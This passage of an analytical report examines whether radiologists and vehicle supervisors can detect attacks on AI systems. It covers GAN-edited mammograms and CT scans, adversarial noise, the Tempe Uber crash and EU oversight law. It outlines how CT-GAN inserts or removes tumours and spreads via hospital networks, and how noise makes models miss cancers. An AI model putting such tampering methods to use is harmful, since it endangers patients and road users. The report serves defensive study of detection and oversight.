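- They judged another 100, all real, without knowing whether any were fake.
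- They judged 436 images, half of them edited.
- They studied 100 training examples, each showing a real mammogram, its edited version and the difference between them, with no further explanation.
- They judged 440 new images, again half of them edited.

The table compares the two mixed sessions. The false alarm rates are approximate because they include every real image that the reader did not call real, even those she marked "unsure". "Unsure" answers made up at most 3% of any reader's answers before training and at most 6% after.

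| Reader | Years in breast imaging | Hits before | False alarms before | Hits after | False alarms after | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% | 61 | 80 |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% | 100 | 130 |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | about 0% | 51% | 3% | 57 | 65 |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% | 51 | 46 |
| 5 | under 1 | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% | 136 | 128 |

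Reader 4 did best, catching 71% of the edited images and wrongly flagging about 6% of the real ones. Reader 5 was close to guessing, since she flagged 44% of the edited images and about 39% of the real ones. Reader 1 had the lowest hit rate but was still better than Reader 2 at telling the two kinds of image apart. Her hit rate was 23 percentage points higher than her false alarm rate, compared with 16 points for Reader 2.

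Neither experience nor reading time predicted success. The reader with 14 years in breast imaging caught the fewest edits before training, and the best reader had half as many years. Reader 4 spent about 7 seconds on each image, while Reader 5 spent nearly 19. Five readers are too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience or reading time, but a hospital could not have identified Reader 4 by her experience or reading speed.

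The table supports a benefit from training only for Reader 3, whose hit rate rose by 16 points while her false alarm rate rose by only about 3. Reader 2's hit rate rose almost as much, but so did her false alarm rate, so she had become more willing to flag images without getting better at recognising the edited ones. Reader 1 caught no more edited images than before and raised more false alarms. Reader 4 hardly changed, and after training Reader 5 flagged real images more often than edited ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude more broadly that training helped four of the five readers to recognise edited images with little or no downside.

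Even her improvement may not come from the training. By the last session she had already judged more than 400 mixed images, and the study had no comparison group that practised without training. But the training was very basic, and explaining where the generator tends to go wrong might help readers more.

After training, both readers also raised more false alarms on images with a real cancer. Reader 2 accepted 64% of these images as real before training but only 31% afterwards, and Reader 1's share fell from 94% to 72%. These figures rest on fewer than 40 images per session, but they suggest that people who have learned to look for painted-in tumours may start to doubt genuine ones. Zhou and colleagues consider false alarms relatively tolerable because the hospital can examine the image further. That is reasonable if someone does so promptly, but otherwise a radiologist who thinks a tumour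 is fake might delay a diagnosis that the patient needs.

The hit rates also reflect how well readers spotted added cancers more than removed ones, because about five in six of the edited images were healthy mammograms made to look cancerous. Among the few images with a cancer removed, Reader 4 caught 68% before training and 84% afterwards, while Reader 5's hit rate fell from 50% to 22%.

### When hardly any images are edited

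Half of the images in the mixed sessions were edited. In a hospital, practically none would be. Suppose 10 of 10,000 mammograms are edited and Reader 4 checks them all, with the same 71% hit rate and 6% false alarm rate:

- edited images caught: 10 × 0.71 ≈ 7
- real images wrongly flagged: 9,990 × 0.06 ≈ 600

About 1 flag in 85 would be correct. Every flag would need a further check, perhaps against the original file on the scanner, and staff might stop taking flags seriously after a few hundred false alarms. Catching seven edits might still justify the work if each check takes a minute, but a hospital probably wouldn't keep doing it if each check meant calling the patient back for another mammogram.

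The 6% false-alarm rate may be too low. In the second session, when every image was real but the readers did not know it, Reader 4 called only 60% of them real. If she did the same in practice, there would be about 4,000 false alarms instead of 600. She improved once she had seen some edited images, and Zhou and colleagues think the presence of edited images helped readers recognise the real ones. This is a reason to show some to reviewers who have never seen an edited mammogram, even though the formal training did little for most readers.

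People can also search differently when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues originally found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of pictures did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working breast clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so at least those seven were not too faint to see.

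The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment and that no patient depended on it. They missed fewer cancers than in the clinic, even though this knowledge might have made them less careful. They also raised somewhat more false alarms, 27% against 20% in the clinic, but that difference could be due to chance.

That pattern suggests that people who rarely find targets become more reluctant to report them, rather than worse at seeing them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, searchers needed much more evidence before they said "present", but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The size of the shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects,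 a possible sign of publication bias.

Such a shift would give Reader 4 fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. If she became so cautious that she caught only half of the edited images, her false alarm rate would drop to about 1.8%, assuming her suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for real and edited images. In 10,000 mammograms she would then catch five edits and raise about 175 false alarms. One flag in 36 would be right, a better ratio than before, but she would miss five edited images instead of three.

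This increase in caution is less certain among reviewers looking for edited images than in cancer screening. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after every picture whether they had been right, but reviewers would hardly ever get that feedback. In some sorting tasks without it, people have even become more willing to report a category as it grew rarer.

Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets during the long stretches that followed, when targets were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that many attempts to reduce the effect have had limited success. Still, a hospital could try brief, regular sessions with known edits instead of a single lesson. Evans and colleagues suggest that their method of slipping known cases into the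 workload could become a routine quality check.

### Why faint noise might be easier to catch

An attacker could leave the tumour alone and add faint noise that makes the model miss it. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may catch this more easily than an edit, even if she can't see the noise, because she can still see the cancer in a mammogram that the model classifies as healthy. With an edited mammogram, what she sees would not contradict the model's output.

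The noise itself would do little to help a radiologist spot an edited mammogram. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) attacked models that classify lung scans, mammograms and brain scans. On mammograms, noise at an ε of about 1 cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 24%. In ordinary photographs, even viewers who have been warned almost always miss noise that faint.

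So the argument holds only if a radiologist actually reads the image. If a hospital lets software clear the apparently healthy mammograms and sends only the rest to a radiologist, nobody will see a cancer that the noise has made the model miss.

The radiologist must also reach her opinion independently of the model's answer. Automation bias makes this difficult if she sees the answer first. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that people rely too much on computer marks, especially when the marks appear at the start, and less so when they appear after the clinician's initial decision. A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch noise attacks should therefore show them the model's output only after they have recorded their own reading, although this loses some of the time the software was supposed to save.

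A radiologist's reading will contradict the misled model's only if she finds the cancer. If radiologists in a clinic miss 30% of cancers, as they did in the study by Evans and colleagues, a noise attack on ten cancers would produce a contradiction in only about seven. In the other three, the radiologist and the model would both report a healthy breast. The miss rate for typical cancers may be lower, because the 50 cancers in that study included some that radiologists had overlooked in earlier screening.

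Under these conditions, the argument holds for the patient, because the radiologist sees a tumour, overrules the model and orders a biopsy. But she has little reason to suspect an attack, since Zhou and colleagues' model missed 30 of 74 cancers even in unedited mammograms. An attacker who added noise to many patients' mammograms could go unnoticed while different radiologists corrected the results one by one.

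Software is much better than people at finding the noise. In the tests by Joel and colleagues, the best detector distinguished clean from altered images with 100% accuracy for lung scans and mammograms and 90% for brain scans. It did worse on even fainter noise, which also did less damage to the diagnosis. An attacker who knew about the detector could presumably try to evade it, but it would still be sensible to combine a detector with a radiologist who reads first.

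### Lung scans, with and without a warning

An earlier experiment on lung scans shows that an independent reading offers no such protection against edits. The radiologists in *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) had to diagnose the images, unlike the Pittsburgh readers, and did so without any suggestion from a model.

To add or remove a tumour, the attack cuts a small cube out of the stack of X-ray slices that makes up a CT scan, blanks the cube's centre, and uses a GAN to fill it in to match the surrounding tissue. The network that adds tumours was trained only on tumours, and the one that removes them only on harmless spots. The program then adds noise like the scanner's, because the filled-in tissue would otherwise look too smooth, and pastes the cube back. The process is automatic, so malware could run it on a hospital network between the scan and the diagnosis. The researchers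 showed that this was feasible by intercepting and altering scans in a real hospital's network, with its permission.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any had been tampered with, spending about ten minutes on each. Of the 90 readings of scans with added tumours (30 scans, three readers), 89 ended in a diagnosis of cancer. Of the 90 readings of scans with tumours removed, 81 found no cancer. The radiologists made almost no mistakes on untouched scans, so their errors on the altered ones came from the attack rather than carelessness. A prize-winning screening model did about as badly on the altered scans.

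Afterwards, the researchers asked the radiologists whether anything had seemed abnormal. One mentioned some noise at the site of one removal, and the others mentioned nothing. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that inattentional blindness may explain this, since people absorbed in one task, here the search for tumours, can overlook something obvious but unrelated.

The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to look for tampering in 20 more scans. The warning helped somewhat with added tumours, but 60% or 70% of them still passed as real (the paper gives both figures). It hardly helped with removals, about 90% of which still succeeded. Together, the three radiologists recognised 2 of 30 places where a tumour had been removed, and reported a removal in 5 of 23 places where there had never been a tumour. These samples are small, but they provide no evidence that any of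 the radiologists could detect a removed tumour.

After their training, Readers 3 and 4 in the mammogram study caught more removals than additions. Removals might be expected to be harder to catch, because a reader who knows about the attack can examine a suspicious tumour closely, whereas a removal leaves nothing to draw her attention. Perhaps the Pittsburgh generator left clearer traces when it erased a cancer. The readers also had only one flat picture to search, instead of a stack of slices.

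Crude edits are much easier to spot. In a further test, Mirsky and colleagues used a program to paste copies of real tumours into healthy scans. One of the radiologists recognised all ten edited scans, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut through airways and had the wrong noise around them. The GAN avoids these flaws because it takes the surrounding tissue into account.

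### Newer generators

Image generators have improved since these two studies, and the older results on mammograms already varied with the method. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2023) summarise several in *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*. In one study, three radiologists distinguished small, edited mammograms from the originals with an area under the curve of 94, mainly because of visible flaws. In another, which used a different kind of GAN, four radiologists scored 54, barely better than guessing. In a third, 55 radiologists could not distinguish larger synthetic mammograms from real ones.

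Diffusion models seem to have made fakes even harder to spot. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* reports that gastroenterologists recognised images from an older GAN as synthetic almost every time, but took more than three quarters of the diffusion images for real photographs or lightly altered ones. A reviewer trained on older fakes may therefore look for flaws that newer ones no longer have.

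The newer studies mostly aimed to produce realistic images for training software or students and did not try to fool a diagnostic model, but they still show what a radiologist can recognise. In *FreeTumor*, Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) inserted tumours into healthy organs in CT scans. They showed 45 of these tumours, mixed with 45 real ones, to 13 radiologists who knew where each tumour was. *CAFusion* (2025) did much the same with lymph nodes and two radiologists.

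Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two general-purpose image generators from OpenAI and Google to make chest X-rays showing a given disease. The generators either worked from a written description alone or altered a healthy person's X-ray to match the description. Four radiologists judged every image. Some of the false alarm rates in the table were calculated from the published accuracy.

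| Images | Radiologists | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours inserted into CT scans (Wu and colleagues) | 13 | 51% | about 29% |
| Synthetic lymph nodes (*CAFusion*) | 2 | 58–62% | 38–40% |
| Chest X-rays generated from text (Wang and colleagues) | 4 | 56% | 8% |
| Healthy chest X-rays altered to show disease (Wang and colleagues) | 4 | 34% | 8% |

The last row is the closest to an edited mammogram because the generator starts from a real patient's X-ray and invents only the disease, leaving the ribs, the heart and the grain of the image mostly right. With the OpenAI model, the hit rate fell to 30%. If 10 in 10,000 images were altered, these radiologists would catch three and wrongly flag about 760 real ones. Four in five images in the experiment were synthetic, which may have made the radiologists more alert than they would be at work.

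Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the altered X-rays they had missed, each next to a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The traces were visible, but the radiologists had needed a real X-ray for comparison. A hospital may have an earlier X-ray of the same patient that could be used this way, but the radiologists in these experiments did not.

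Some recent fakes are easier to spot. In *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), two trainee breast specialists sorted real and synthetic scans with 73% and 77% accuracy. By contrast, the one physician in *LesionStudio* (2026) had an area under the curve of 49 out of 100 for lesions inserted into another kind of scan, no better than guessing. That score is uncertain, with a margin of error from 34 to 64, because the test used only one reader and 30 inserted lesions.

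A warning makes a difference here too. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the abstract of a 2026 study by Tordjman and colleagues, in which 17 radiologists assessed X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them. Seven of the 17 (41%) realised that the set contained AI-generated images, but the abstract does not give the share of fakes they caught. Once warned, the radiologists sorted real and generated X-rays with 75% accuracy. The fakes were generated in full, and such images tend to look too perfect. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) mentions overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and unusually clean fractures. Altering a small part of a real X-ray will leave fewer such signs.

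Newer studies give mixed results on whether experience helps. Tordjman and colleagues found no link between years of practice and accuracy, although specialists in bones and muscles did better than others. In Wu and colleagues' study, junior radiologists caught only 42% of the inserted tumours. Their false alarm rate was about the same as the whole group's, so they were worse at detection rather than more cautious. Of the four radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study, the one with four years of experience caught about 5% of the X-rays altered with the OpenAI model, but the best of the others had 13 years, even though the group included someone with 20. Beginners may be at a disadvantage, but seniority is a poor way to choose a reviewer, and testing candidates on known fakes would be more reliable.

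A hospital might also check images with a second AI model. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, erased lesions from scans and other medical images and tested whether nine commercial models still reported them. Specialists accepted 20 of 36 erasures, and on those 20 the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models resist the attack, because they also reported lesions on 9% to 31% of unedited images that had never shown one. Their answers were apparently based partly on the question, or on what usually appears in such images. A radiologist who disagreed with such a model would therefore learn little about whether someone had edited the image.

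Digital signatures are a more dependable check and don't rely on how an image looks. The scanner can attach to each file a code computed from the image, which no longer matches if anyone changes a single pixel. Mirsky and colleagues called this the best way to detect their attack. The standard file format for medical images already supported signatures in 2019, but they had not seen a hospital system use them. Both RSNA and Wang and colleagues were still recommending signatures in 2026. A signature can't expose tampering that happens before the scanner signs the image, and a viewing program has to verify it every time. But it detects clumsy and perfect edits equally well, and an unaltered file should pass however odd it looks to the radiologist.

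## People supervising automated vehicles

The radiologists in the last section could study a still image for as long as they liked, and in many of the experiments they knew that some images were fake. Someone supervising an automated vehicle has a few seconds to notice that the car is about to do something dangerous, whatever the cause, and she isn't looking for altered images.

If an attacker adds noise to an automated vehicle's camera image, a driver looking through the windscreen still sees the real street, with the pedestrian in it. She can't see the noise, but she doesn't need to, which makes her task easier in one respect. She does have to be watching the road and act in time.

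### What each supervisor sees

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test vehicle and takes over if the automated driving system fails. In the Uber test car discussed below, the safety driver could see the road and a tablet showing the route and the car's movement. The driver of a partly automated car, which steers and keeps its distance but needs constant supervision, also sees the road directly. Some of these cars have a large screen in the centre of the dashboard. Colley and colleagues modelled one of the displays in their study of segmented video on the Tesla and Mercedes screens.

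A remote assistant sees the street only through the car's sensors. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live video from the outside cameras, which assistants can rewind, and a 3D drawing of what the car perceives. In early 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Zoox's letter says its assistants can see what the driving system perceives and what it plans to do next. At Motional, the car usually stops and proposes a plan, which the assistant approves or replaces.

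None of these documents mentions showing anyone the predicted segmentation. The 3D drawing may be partly based on one, but a drawing of tidy boxes and figures would probably not include the ragged walls that Metzen and colleagues expected to make viewers suspicious. An assistant who compared the drawing with the camera picture could still notice a missing pedestrian, but only if she looked at the right moment.

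### Remote assistants wait for a request

Remote assistants usually do not watch a vehicle before it needs help. Waymo's letter says its assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle and are not expected to work out when to intervene. They answer questions from the car, typically within seconds, and then wait for the next request. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of help requests and connect only to the vehicles the software assigns to them. Zoox says it monitors its fleet, but its assistants also get involved only after a request.

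Waymo's present staff could not watch every car. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, and the cars together drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If each car averages 20 miles an hour, a guess for city traffic, about 1,200 are moving at once, or 17 for each assistant.

An attack that makes the software confidently overlook a pedestrian would not trigger a request for human help. Similarly, in the jewellery shop described in the section on street scenes, people look at the camera picture only after the software has reported somebody. An attack that leaves the software uncertain might trigger a request, but Waymo says that it did not design these requests for avoiding collisions, which it leaves entirely to the car. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a collision between a Waymo car and a schoolchild, who reported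 minor injuries. Its account mentions the remote assistant only after the impact, when the assistant called the emergency services and later helped to move the car.

A remote assistant can give a wrong answer even when the car prompts them with the right question. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such case in Austin, Texas. An empty Waymo car had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. It prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the signs were still out. Nobody was hurt, and the investigators have not yet explained the answer.

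Here the car had been right to stop, and the human check introduced the mistake. The companies say their systems reject unsafe advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions that claim because of this case. The report also notes that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how often the assistants are wrong.

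In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests that a car waiting for remote help could count as a human-supervised vehicle for a few tens of seconds. Waymo insists that its system remains in charge throughout. Either way, the supervision starts only once the car detects that it has a problem.

Some vehicles still have a person on board; Markey's office describes in-person supervision as typical for Motional. A safety driver is much better placed to catch a silent failure because she can see the road before the software reports anything.

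### Two seconds at 50 km/h

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If a driver takes two seconds to notice a danger and react, the car travels 28 metres before it starts to slow. Hard braking on a dry road then takes roughly another 11 metres, for a total of 39 metres.

The driver has less time if she first waits to see whether the car will brake by itself. Suppose the car normally brakes gently for pedestrians, at 3 metres per second squared, and so has to start 32 metres before the crossing. If the software has missed the pedestrian, nothing looks wrong until that point. A driver who reacts two seconds later has 4 metres left and reaches the crossing at about 38 km/h, even if she brakes as hard as she can. To stop in time, she would have to react within about 1.5 seconds.

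So a safety driver has to watch for pedestrians as if she were driving, not just for the car's mistakes, and be ready to brake before she knows whether the car has detected them. She will sometimes take over from a car that was about to brake correctly, which is a kind of false alarm.

The laboratory studies in earlier sections mostly gave people more time than this. The table converts their viewing times into the distance that a car would cover at 50 km/h:

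| Task | Time per image or pair | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an animal after a very brief glimpse | 0.063 seconds | 0.9 m |
| Rating how natural a physical attack looks | 2.5 seconds | 35 m |
| Comparing a photograph with an altered copy | 5 seconds | 69 m |
| Rating recoloured and regenerated images | about 7 seconds | 97 m |

These participants were checking pictures for alterations, which a driver rarely needs to do. The comparison with drivers matters more for altered signs and road patches, which a driver could see on the street. A driver who took seven seconds to decide that a sign looked odd would usually have passed it by then.

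Connection delay is a small part of the time a remote assistant needs to respond. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, and much farther in the seconds an assistant needs to understand an unfamiliar scene.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the system, but its software failed in much the way an attacker might want. It tracked a person in plain view for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian.

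The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The timeline refers to lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | had not yet detected the pedestrian | looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | radar detected an object, classified as a vehicle | looking down |
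| 5.2 | lidar detected an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | classification switched between vehicle and unknown object | looking down |
| 2.6 | bicycle, not in the car's path | looking down |
| 1.5 | unknown object, partly in the car's path; planned to steer around it | looking down |
| 1.2 | bicycle in the car's path; withheld braking for one second | looking down |
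| 1 | still withholding braking | looked up |
| 0.2 | sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | switched off when the operator took the wheel | began to steer left |

The changing labels caused much of the problem because the software discarded the object's earlier positions each time its classification changed, and so lost the evidence that it was moving across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

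Uber had programmed the one-second pause to avoid violent braking for false alarms. During that second, the system was meant to check the danger and the operator to take over if necessary, but the system did not warn her that the pause had begun. The car was still travelling at 63 km/h when it hit the woman.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The tablet did not show how the system was classifying objects, but a display of the changing labels would have been little help while she was looking down.

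The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a night-time reconstruction, a police officer at the wheel could see a person in similar clothing from 194 metres away. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly and doing too little about operators who come to rely on the automation. It wrote that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures.

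One operator who was watching television is weak evidence of how well a conscientious supervisor would do. But she was not an obviously bad choice for the job. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had no reprimands, and had received an award for her performance. Her supervisors could have discovered the phone from the camera inside the car, but they rarely looked at the recordings.

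About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road but also look away at times to record events on the tablet. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because Volvo's radar could interfere with the test system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and slowed the car to under 16 km/h in the other three.

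The simulations suggest that, at least for failures of this kind, a separate braking system is easier to provide than a more vigilant person. Such a system can catch some of the main system's mistakes, and boredom doesn't make it less reliable. It would help against an attack only if the same alteration did not also fool it, a problem that came up earlier with pairs of neural networks. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on during tests, returned to two operators, and installed a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away for several seconds.

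### Long watches and slow takeovers

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals on long watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour session. Each one was easy to see, so the hard part was continuing to expect it.

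Reliable automation adds to the problem because people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The board's review of the research cites evidence of complacency, or insufficient monitoring, from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. Better driving software can therefore make its supervisor less effective, even as it makes the car safer overall. Successful attacks would presumably be even rarer than ordinary failures, and a supervisor might never encounter one in her career.

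People who supervise automated vehicles still work for longer than Mackworth's half hour. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its assistants ten minutes off after every 75 minutes. These remote jobs are less vulnerable to the decline that Mackworth measured, because assistants answer one question after another instead of waiting hours for a rare event. They may still get careless if almost every question has the same answer.

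A driver who has stopped paying attention also needs time to take control again. In a simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to resume driving when nothing urgent was happening. The participants took between about 2 and 26 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels between 26 and 357 metres. Drivers react faster in emergencies, so the upper figure overstates the delay when a pedestrian is in the road. But a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know which way to steer.

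The Tempe operator could respond quickly when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was switching off, and she had control three seconds later. At the speed she was travelling just before the crash, the car would have covered about 59 metres in that time. An adversarial example that hides a pedestrian would normally trigger no such alert. Takeover times measured from an alarm therefore leave out the hardest part of the task, noticing that something is wrong without an alarm.

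Cameras that track the driver's eyes address part of this problem. They can detect when a driver is looking at a phone, but they can't easily detect whether a driver facing the road has noticed a pedestrian on it.

### Would a segmentation display expose an attack?

If supervisors can't tell what the software has detected, one remedy is to show them. Colley and colleagues proposed this for passengers in automated cars, hoping that seeing the car's detections, including its failures, would bring passengers' trust into line with the car's real abilities.

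The same researchers ran a study with a simulated drive before the one with real video from Ulm described at the start. Thirty-two people watched five versions of a 50-second ride through a busy city. One version had no display. In the other four, coloured shapes marked the detected road users, either on a tablet or over the scene as augmented reality, and with or without road signs. The simulated software coloured every object perfectly.

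| Version | Trust | Self-rated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 4.29 | 16.3 |
| Tablet, road users and signs | 4.65 | 16.9 |
| Augmented reality, road users and signs | 5.17 | 19.6 |

Augmented reality was clearly better than the tablet. It also took less mental effort, probably because viewers did not have to match a small screen with the street. Trust was higher with augmented reality than with no display, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

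In the Ulm study, the flawed overlay raised awareness from 16.6 to 21.0. Trust was almost unchanged, at 3.31 without the overlay and 3.32 with it, and the difference in mental effort was too small to be reliable.

People felt better informed without trusting the car more, but the awareness score came from a questionnaire about how well they thought they understood the situation. The researchers did not test whether participants noticed particular errors, and had told them to follow the detections closely, which a passenger on a daily commute may not do. Viewers also rated the car's recognition more highly with the flawed overlay than without it.

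The display could also make safety drivers less alert. One participant in the first study felt safer with it, and wrote that without it "I was alert at every encounter". That relief is welcome for a passenger but could be dangerous in a safety driver, whose job is to stay alert.

If an attack makes the network relabel a pedestrian as road, an overlay that colours only road users and signs would leave her uncoloured while colouring the other people on the crossing. Anyone who looked at her could see that the software had missed her. However, the colours draw the eye to what the software has found, so the viewer has to notice the one person without a highlight. In the mammography study described earlier, even radiologists who were looking for cancers found fewer when the software had failed to mark them.

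In other studies, displays tended to reassure people. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance (2019)*, a display with little information raised drivers' trust but did not improve their understanding of obstacles. Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, showed 20 people four kinds of display in virtual reality. All four increased trust and perceived safety compared with no display. They differed only slightly in effect, which suggests that having any display at all accounted for much of the increase.

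People also seem to judge the car by the quality of its display. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) reports that when viewers disliked a visualisation, they also rated the vehicle's abilities lower, although there were signs of excessive trust overall. This tendency could help people notice the universal perturbation from 2017, whose ragged output would look bad on any overlay, but it would make an attack with tidy output more convincing. One viewer in Ulm asked for the flicker to be smoothed out, but a designer who did this would also remove a sign of genuine uncertainty.

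Showing the uncertainty explicitly may be more useful. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations (2026)* cites an experiment by Beller and colleagues in which a simple uncertainty symbol improved awareness and trust, and gave drivers more time before a collision when they had to take over. It also cites a study by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who saw the car's uncertainty took over sooner and trusted the car less.

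This kind of warning suits ordinary failures and crude attacks, where the software can detect that it may be wrong. It fails when the network gives a wrong output with high confidence, as with some of the attacks that software detectors struggled to find. The driver would then see a reassuring symbol next to an incorrect picture of the road.

No experiment has yet tested whether the overlay helps more people notice an error than it falsely reassures. Researchers could show people drives in which an attack removes some pedestrians from the overlay, drives with no attack, and drives without an overlay, and measure how soon they brake in each.

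### What the law expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act has separate requirements for human oversight and for robustness. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to take technical measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples.

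A provider therefore can't meet Article 15 just by having a person watch a screen. The division fits the evidence, because an overseer can stop a car that is behaving badly but often can't see the cause. Article 14's call for awareness of automation bias is reasonable but optimistic, since the research on complacency gives little reason to think that awareness alone keeps people attentive.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 if the systems are stand-alone (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and from 2 August 2028 if they are built into a product or serve as a safety component of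 one (the law firm VdA).

The Act largely leaves vehicles to type approval, a separate system in which an authority certifies a model before the manufacturer may sell it, so the second date is not a deadline for cars. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the European Commission to take the requirements of Articles 14 and 15 into account when it writes new approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles, but those articles do not bind car makers directly. How much a driver or remote assistant will have to be able to notice depends on those rules.

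In the United States, the NTSB can only recommend safety measures. After the Tempe crash, it asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies submit safety assessments before testing automated vehicles on public roads. At the time, 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Markey's office found in 2026 that there were still no federal standards for remote assistance, including for how quickly an assistant has to respond.
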